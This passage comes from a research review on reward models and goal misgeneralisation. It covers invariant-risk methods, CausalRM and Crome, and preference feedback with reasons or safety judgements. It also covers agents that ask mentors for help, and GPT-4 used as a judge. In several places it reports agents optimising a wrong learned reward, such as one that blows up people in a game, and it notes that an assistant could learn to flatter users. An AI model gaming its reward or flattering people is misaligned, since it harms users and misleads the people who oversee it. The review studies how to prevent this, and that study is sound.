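Developers can also search for a reward model's biases first, then train against them. He and colleagues fine-tuned reward models against biases that their explainer had revealed. They had a language model add these behaviours to the worse answer in each pair, then trained the reward model to prefer the better answer anyway. Somebody still has to judge which behaviours are unrelated to quality, but only after seeing what the model responds to. *UNMASK* (2026) reports finding no significant surface feature among 95 candidates in one part of RewardBench 2. Either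 none exists or the method's vocabulary of features was too narrow to express one, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Invariance learned in a few environments

Another way to avoid naming spurious features is to look for relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this in 2019. IRM uses data from several environments, such as different websites, and seeks features for which the same classifier is best in all of them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when this succeeds.

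The analysis assumes that causal features relate to the correct label in the same way in every environment, that the relation between spurious features and the label varies, and that each environment provides unlimited data. If everything is linear, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right classifier when there are more environments than spurious features, and relies on spurious features when there are not.

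For example, suppose that good answers on one website have, on average, 1 more unit of length and 3 more units of jargon than bad ones, while on another website they have 3 more units of length and 1 more of jargon. Neither difference is stable, but they add up to 4 on both sites, so "length plus jargon" looks like a causal feature. A third website where both differences are 1 would reveal the mistake, because the sum there is 2. Text has a great many spurious features, but developers rarely have even a dozen distinct sources of preferences.

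The result is worse without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that nearly minimises IRM's objective and is almost identical to the correct classifier on the training data. In environments sufficiently different from those in training, it behaves like a classifier trained the ordinary way, and its accuracy is close to zero where the spurious correlations reverse. They extend their results to several alternatives to IRM.

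Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can do worse than ordinary training, even on very simple problems of the kind that motivated it. But they trace this mainly to the gap between the simplified linear version that people use and the full method, so a better implementation might help. The linear theorem is also a partial answer to the critics, because it guarantees success once the environments are varied enough.

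The critique applies most directly to CausalRM, whose theorem requires varied environments that the training doesn't supply. Given the non-linear result, CausalRM's steady scores across the lengths in the test data are also little evidence that its scores would stay steady for far longer answers. The critique applies less to Crome, because an edited pair shows the effect of an attribute directly, without needing an environment in which a correlation happens to break. Crome's weakness is the quality of the edits. Wang and colleagues' penalty treats the values of one named factor much as IRM treats environments, but it doesn't cover other factors.

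### Benchmarks and stronger optimisation

A reward model can gain accuracy on a benchmark by relying on the benchmark's own spurious features. *UNMASK* describes several in RewardBench 2, found without instructions to look for them. In the safety part, the wording of apologetic refusals predicted the label with perfect precision. In another part, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. If the original RewardBench has the same pattern, a reward model could gain accuracy on safety just by favouring apologetic refusals. This doesn't seem to explain Crome's gain, because choosing answers with Crome led to refusals of harmless requests about as often as choosing them with an ordinary reward model (6.0 against 5.8 per cent).

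Optimising against a reward model is a harder test, and the papers do this to different degrees. Srivastava and colleagues never train a policy on Crome's reward. They sample up to 32 answers from a fixed model and keep the one that Crome ranks highest. By the standard formula, choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most about 2.5 nats, which is too little to reach most of the rare answers that worry Fluri and colleagues.

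Even this mild pressure made attacks succeed more often, though the increase was smaller with Crome. As the number of sampled answers to harmful prompts rose from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8 to 42.1 per cent with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2 to 39.4 per cent with Crome.

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained policies with reinforcement learning and tracked both the learned reward and the share of correct maths answers. The two diverged to varying degrees with the rival reward models but continued to move together with CausalRM. InfoRM, which uses only a bottleneck, did worst, at 48.0 per cent correct. Part of its low score came from policies that stopped writing their final answers in the required format, so the score understates how well they reasoned.

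Dialogue has no correct answers to count, so the researchers used Qwen3-Max to compare the policies. It rated the policy trained on CausalRM better in 54.8 per cent of cases, the policy trained on the ordinary reward better in 12.1 per cent, and the rest as ties. Two other language models produced the same overall ranking, so the result is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge, though all three could share the same bias.

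### Shifts the designers had not anticipated

No experiment in these papers used a spurious feature that people other than the designers had chosen and hidden from them. Wang and colleagues tested only factors that they also penalised. Yang and colleagues planted the spurious phrase themselves, although CausalRM received no information about it.

The tests of CausalRM on other datasets come closer to new situations, because those datasets differ from the training data in ways that nobody controlled. CausalRM raised accuracy from 58.5 to 66.2 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but on SHP, another preference dataset, it scored 53.9 per cent against the ordinary model's 54.2. Datasets differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from these figures which spurious features, if any, CausalRM had learned to ignore.

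reWordBench is the best test of this kind, because other researchers designed it and Crome's training included none of its alterations. Some are quite odd, such as encoding the prompt in a simple cipher or writing "# bad" after every line of the correct code. In the version that reads both answers at once, Crome did better than its rivals on 21 of 23 alterations. But Srivastava and colleagues knew the benchmark well, having rebuilt it from the published description because the data weren't public. They say that Crome's response to drastically different kinds of spurious correlation "remains an empirical question".

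## Studies in which people explain preferences or answer an agent's questions

CausalRM, Crome and similar methods try to infer why people preferred one answer to another. It might be simpler to ask people to give a reason with each choice, or to answer questions that distinguish between possible reasons. Some agents also ask for help after deployment, when they encounter something unfamiliar. Researchers have mostly tested these ideas in small simulated worlds, often with programs standing in for people.

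### What a choice leaves open

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison in its training data shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. These choices can't show whether size or colour matters, just as the comparisons in the earlier example couldn't separate correctness from length. Each choice between two options also conveys at most one bit of information.

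Suppose the robot initially considers the two reasons equally likely, and people pick the option they value more 88 per cent of the time. The table shows how different kinds of feedback would change the robot's estimate. The last row assumes that people name their real reason nine times out of ten.

| Feedback | Probability that size is the reason (%) |
|---|---|
| Prefers a large red box to a small blue one | 50 |
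| Prefers a large blue box to a small red one | 88 |
| Prefers the large blue box twice | 98 |
| Prefers the large red box "because it is larger" | 90 |

The large blue box is informative because the two reasons now predict different choices. Pairs like this supply the feature combinations that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's positivity assumption requires, and Crome creates similar pairs by editing answers.

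A stated reason gives much the same result without a new pair. It can also convey more than one bit of information. For example, naming the right feature out of eight equally plausible ones would convey three bits. But stated reasons help only if they are usually right. If people cited size and colour equally often whatever their real reason, the last row would stay at 50 per cent.

### Preferences with written reasons

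Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses a written reason to restrict what the reward model can learn from a choice:

1. A network turns a recorded attempt into a vector, φ.
2. A fixed language model turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ.
3. The reward is the product φ·θ.
4. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder, which splits the reward in the same way.
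5. Training pushes the part along ψ to predict the choice by itself, and pushes the remainder to give both attempts the same reward.

Suppose the reason points along the first of two axes and θ is (0.8, 0.6). If the network represents the chosen attempt as (0, 2) and the rejected one as (0, 0), the chosen attempt scores 1.2 higher. Ordinary training would allow this, but ReCouPLe penalises it because the whole difference comes from the axis unrelated to the reason. Representing the chosen attempt as (1.5, 0) gives the same difference without the penalty.

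However, this procedure doesn't guarantee that the first axis represents size. If large boxes are always red, the network could put redness on that axis and still satisfy every condition. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger of two cubes was always red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the robot had to push or place it. All four tasks came with the reason "the cube is larger", so an axis that represented redness would give the wrong answer in half of them.

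The researchers then swapped the colours and tested whether the reward model still gave higher rewards to attempts that moved the larger cube. The table shows the percentage of correct preferences when the model's input was images. The method in the third column uses the reasons as an extra training signal but does not split the reward.

| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, reasons as extra signal | Four tasks, ReCouPLe |
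|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 16.7 | 53.3 | 80.7 | 96.0 |
| Push | 61.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Place | 46.0 | 83.3 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Pull | 5.3 | 58.7 | 83.3 | 98.0 |

Adding tasks helped even without reasons, and adding reasons helped further. With only the picking and pushing tasks, ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking was 70.7 per cent, so its performance also depended on the variety of tasks. The gains were smaller when the model received the cubes' properties directly instead of images, and on the pulling task ReCouPLe did slightly worse than training without reasons (86.0 against 90.7 per cent).

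Developers may not need a reason for every choice. In a version with two tasks and no images, accuracy on picking was 82.0 per cent with all the reasons, 78.3 per cent with a quarter of them, and 60.0 per cent with none.

These experiments used a program in place of people. It chose the attempt with the larger cube and gave a reason that was always true and complete. People's reasons would often leave something out, and a second set of tasks gives some idea of the effect. In those tasks, several things contributed to the true reward, and the program named one at random, favouring those that had counted most. A looser version of ReCouPLe lets the remainder differ between attempts as long as the stated reason counts for more. When the background colour was misleading, it got 79.3 and 90.0 per cent of preferences right on two tasks, compared with 71.3 and 76.0 per cent for the strict version.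 The strict version probably did worse because it treats every property the reason doesn't mention as irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues assume that reasons are reliable, but acknowledge that real ones may be noisy.

### Preferences with safety judgements

A reason can be as simple as a judgement that something was dangerous. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from people in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, for a racing game in which the car should cover as much of the track as possible without driving onto the grass.

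The DROPJ method first learns a world model, a simulator built from recordings of earlier driving. A person drives in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and the method cuts the recordings into short clips. The person then sees two clips at a time and says whether each is safe and, if both are, which is better. The answers determine the probability that the reward model should give to the first clip being preferred.

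| Answers | Target probability | Lead in reward that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 | No finite lead is enough |
| Both safe, first better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preference about speed, training stops widening the gap between the two clips' scores once the better clip leads by 1.10. For a preference about safety, training never stops widening it. Kazantzidis and colleagues present the priority of safety as a theorem, but their proof shows only that safety labels have a stronger effect on a reward model whose predictions are still uncertain. It doesn't guarantee that the resulting car will be safe.

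After 500 pairs, the car trained with this method slowed down for bends. It drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences alone, but it also covered significantly less track than the best of those cars. The extra questions added little time, raising the average per pair from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds and the whole session from 59 to 66 minutes.

A second person later answered the same questions, and the car trained on those answers performed about as well and never touched the grass. When both people answered, they disagreed on 2 per cent of the pairs that involved danger and 23 per cent of the others. However, they could skip unclear pairs, and both skipped 172 of the 600.

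The researchers also tested the effect of wrong answers by randomly changing some of the originals. Changing 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm, because those answers can move the target only between 0.25 and 0.75. Errors about danger did far more harm. The car coped to some extent when up to 10 per cent of the answers about danger were wrong, but failed when more than 15 per cent were.

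Another test suggests that judging a clip unsafe doesn't identify the feature that causes the danger. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. The person had said only that a clip was unsafe, and the unsafe surface was green in every clip. The world model may have contributed, since it hadn't been trained on the new colours either.

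When there are several hazards, developers also have to decide how much weight to give each one. In a version with potholes, lowering the target for pothole judgements from 1 to 0.95 while keeping the target for grass at 1 made the car hit more potholes, though it almost never left the road. Swapping the two targets made the car swerve onto the grass to avoid potholes. With other cars present, giving collisions less weight also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

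### Questions about neglected features

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, choose which pairs to show a person based on what earlier teaching left out, instead of adding reasons or safety judgements to whatever pairs the person happens to see. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug upright and away from the laptop, but pay little attention to how close it passes to someone nearby. The robot could then be confident but wrong about how far to stay from people.

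Mistaken confidence makes a robot ask the wrong questions. Suppose demonstrations lead a robot to assign a 95 per cent probability to "pass close to people", when it should keep away. It can ask a person to choose between two paths that differ only in their distance from people, and people choose the path they prefer 88 per cent of the time. Because the robot already predicts the answer with some confidence, the question's expected information gain is only 0.10 bits, and the robot may well ask about something else. If it does ask this question, one correct answer raises the probability of "keep away" from 5 to 28 per cent, and a second raises it to 74 per cent. If the robot had started at 50 per cent, the expected gain would have been 0.47 bits, and one correct answer would have raised the probability to 88 per cent.

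Merker and colleagues therefore edit the robot's estimates before it asks anything. With help from a language model, an earlier method examines the demonstrations and sorts a list of features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards them for the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then asks the question it expects to be most informative, usually about a neglected feature.

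In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, this method improved the reward of the paths the robot rated highest by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard question selection. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Removing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates of features that mattered.

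If the method wrongly diagnoses a feature as neglected, it discards good information. In some simulations it made this mistake with well-taught features, such as the cup's height above the table. The robot then started from a worse estimate and had to ask extra questions to relearn what the demonstrations had shown. The method also requires the correct feature to be on the list from the start.

The researchers tested the method on 12 people, who answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions. These varied whether the robot's estimates were edited and whether the questions came with an explanation. Each explanation included the name of the neglected feature and a request to focus on it. Editing the estimates and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations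 also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported.

These results come from favourable conditions. The robot received the true list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them itself. Participants were also told beforehand what the robot was supposed to do and saw three good examples. The study therefore measured how well people can convey a goal they were given, which may be easier than conveying their own.

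Explanations also have a drawback. One participant was unsure how much the named feature should count relative to the others, and the simulations show that this is a real problem. If people consider only the distance to the person, the robot can learn from their answers to keep away, but not how much that matters compared with protecting the laptop. With one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. It got worse because the weight on the neglected feature kept growing, and the method limits the overall size of the weights, so the others shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening people's attention again as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

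### Asking an expert after deployment

People give all of this feedback before deployment, and it depends on someone having thought of the relevant features. An agent that could recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help might cope with changes nobody foresaw. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun by moving the coin after training, as Langosco and colleagues had. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the expert and supplied a move whenever the first agent asked.

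The researchers compared several rules for when to ask. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, for example by asking when even its most likely move had a low probability. Two others used an anomaly detector, a network trained to recognise observations unlike those seen in training. One detector examined the image and the other the agent's internal activity. The researchers compared rules that asked equally often instead of subtracting a penalty for asking, because that penalty would vary so much between applications.

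Every rule that used uncertainty to decide when to ask did better than never asking, even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent usually asked too late. It ran past the coin without asking, and began to ask repeatedly only after it reached the wall at the far right. In a surgical robot or a self-driving car, asking after the mistake could be useless.

Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the rules based on uncertainty and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread throughout the level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

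To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly in the new levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. The rule given the image triggered a request for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's internal activity triggered one 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it wasn't. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the agent's internal activity probably doesn't represent the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to their agent's estimate of future reward.

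Goal misgeneralisation is an especially hard case for this approach. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for missing the coin and 0.5 for asking a question. It should then ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 5 per cent. But an agent that has learned to seek the wall instead of the coin is following a familiar route to a familiar place, so it may estimate that probability as close to zero, however large the penalty for a mistake.

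### Results on more tasks

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Its scoring method deducts a fraction α of the average reward per step every time the expert takes over. With α = 1, an agent that always handed over control would score about zero. The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, averaging over several values of α.

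No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of uncertainty did better than an anomaly detector in 10 of them. The methods often did far worse than a rule the researchers trained with access to the expert and the test environments.

Before the new situations arrive, a developer has to set the threshold for asking. To choose it, the researchers train a deliberately weak copy of the agent on a few training tasks, have the original agent act as the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. This gave good results in most of the environments, but the developer needs a rough idea of how badly the agent will do after deployment. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak copy.

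The tested changes included larger mazes, harder levels and new block colours. These mainly test whether an agent asks when it lacks skill, and are less informative about a skilled agent with the wrong goal.

### When asking is provably enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent needs to ask a mentor for help to avoid irreparable mistakes. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks compound. An agent with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step has less than 1 chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 steps. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to be learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can ask less and less often and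 still be nearly as safe as the mentor.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn a high reward. They prove that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor on average over time, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. This holds even if the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice and can't start again after a mistake.

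The main assumption is that the agent has a measure of distance between situations, and that what it has learned in one situation applies to others nearby. It can then act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. Such a measure may be hard to find. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes very few pixels, so the new level looks almost the same as a training level, although the right behaviour is quite different. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the detector that examined images barely beat the rules based on uncertainty.

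The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. For situations described by n dimensions, the bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth then takes 10^(2n + 2) times as many steps, which is a million times for n = 2 and 10²² times for n = 10. An agent might do much better than the bound in practice. Since the proof compares the agent with its mentor, the guarantee doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes.

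### Keeping more than one interpretation of the goal

The CoinRun agent doesn't ask about the coin because it has learned only one interpretation of its goal. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, proposes that agents should keep several interpretations, an approach he calls concept extrapolation. The agent looks for different reward functions that all fit its training data, identifies where they disagree in new situations, and resolves the disagreement later.

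Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an algorithm for this, called ACE:

1. The agent trains in levels with the coin at the far right.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward information.
3. The algorithm compares these levels with the training data and produces two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
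4. A person sees one image that each candidate scores highly and picks the better one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The person's choice provides one bit of information, as does a choice between the large red box and the small blue one. Here it resolves the ambiguity because the algorithm has found a pair of images on which the two candidates disagree. The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that gets no answer and maximises the average of the two candidates. The table gives results for 50,000 new levels.

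| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42 |
| Agent with the person's answer | 71.70 |

Compared with random movement to the right, ordinary training gains 3.6 percentage points and ACE with the answer gains 16.2. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This supports the idea that the ACE agent had a different goal and wasn't just more skilful.

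The paper's full title overstates the result by saying that it solves goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, since the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The researchers give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it's unclear how much of the remaining failure is due to difficult levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the two candidates. Published methods with a similar aim train one network to make several predictions that all fit the labelled data but are kept from agreeing too closely on unlabelled data.

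ACE needs access to the new levels to find the disagreement. It could explore 50 of them safely because a CoinRun character's death has no serious consequences. The intended goal must also be among the candidates. If both candidates were wrong, the person could only choose the less bad one. More ambiguities would also require more questions. Ten independent ambiguities with two options each would leave 1,024 possible goals, and identifying one would take ten answers even if the questions were perfectly chosen.

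### Noticing that a reward estimate is probably wrong

Armstrong's other proposal, value correction, is meant for an agent that has already begun to optimise the wrong reward. He demonstrated it in a simple game in which people flee across the screen from left to right. The player can drill through obstacles to let them escape, or blow up one of the people, which clears some obstacles but also kills anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows whenever someone escapes, and a large frowning face appears after an explosion to show that it was a mistake.

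The agent learned its reward from recordings of good play. It mostly learned to value the growth of the yellow bar, which always accompanied an escape. The frowning face is also yellow and covers the bar, so the learned reward scored it even higher than an escape. An agent trained on this reward blew up everyone it could.

To detect the error, the agent compared the images that scored highly during its own play with the high-scoring images from the recordings. A simple classifier learned to tell the two groups apart almost immediately, much faster than it learned to separate earlier levels from later ones. The agent then learned a second reward from the same recordings, this time counting the suspicious images as bad. Optimising this reward produced images that the classifier couldn't easily distinguish from those in the recordings, and the resulting policy saved nearly everyone.

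A difference from the training data doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong. An agent that found a better way to rescue people would also produce unfamiliar images, and this procedure would teach it to avoid them. The agent therefore has to decide how far to trust each reward. In the game, using the lower of the two rewards for every outcome worked well, but averaging them gave unstable results, and giving the original reward twice the weight was disastrous. Averaging had worked for the prudent agent in CoinRun, presumably because a character can get the coin and also go to the right, whereas an agent can't both rescue people and blow them up.

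The method also depends on the error producing images that are easy to detect, such as a large yellow face. If an assistant had learned to flatter its users, the error might be harder to detect, because its answers could look much like the good ones in its training data.

### A language model as the source of feedback

All of these methods are limited by how much time people can give, so some researchers have tried using a language model instead. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, did this with Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. They trained an agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in or near the top right corner, then showed 300 of its attempts to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80 per cent of queries, the model identified that the agent could be confusing the cheese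 with its location. It also listed other possible problems, and the researchers chose which one to act on.

They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and asked GPT-4 to compare 1,800 pairs of attempts. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever attempt came second, so they had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They fitted a reward model to these judgements and used it to train the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes. This was meant to imitate cases where developers can't change the training environment or don't have the true reward for a changed one.

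The judge solved only 10 per cent of the mazes it attempted, and those needed three moves or fewer. But it was right 77 per cent of the time about whether a given path reached the cheese, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much stronger language models have since appeared, so these figures are weak evidence of how current ones would perform, but they support the more general claim that a judge can be useful without being able to do the task.

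How much the feedback helped depended on how widely the cheese's position varied during training. The researchers placed the cheese within a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. The agent trained on GPT-4's judgements found cheese in new places more often than an ordinary agent at seven of the ten sizes, and about as often at the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. In the larger regions, ordinary training already taught the agent to look for cheese, so the feedback had less to correct.

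At size 1 the cheese was always in the corner, and the feedback made no difference. The reward model had learned from mazes in which the cheese and the corner were apart, so it could have learned to reward reaching the cheese rather than the corner. But the agent then trained only in mazes where reaching one meant reaching the other.
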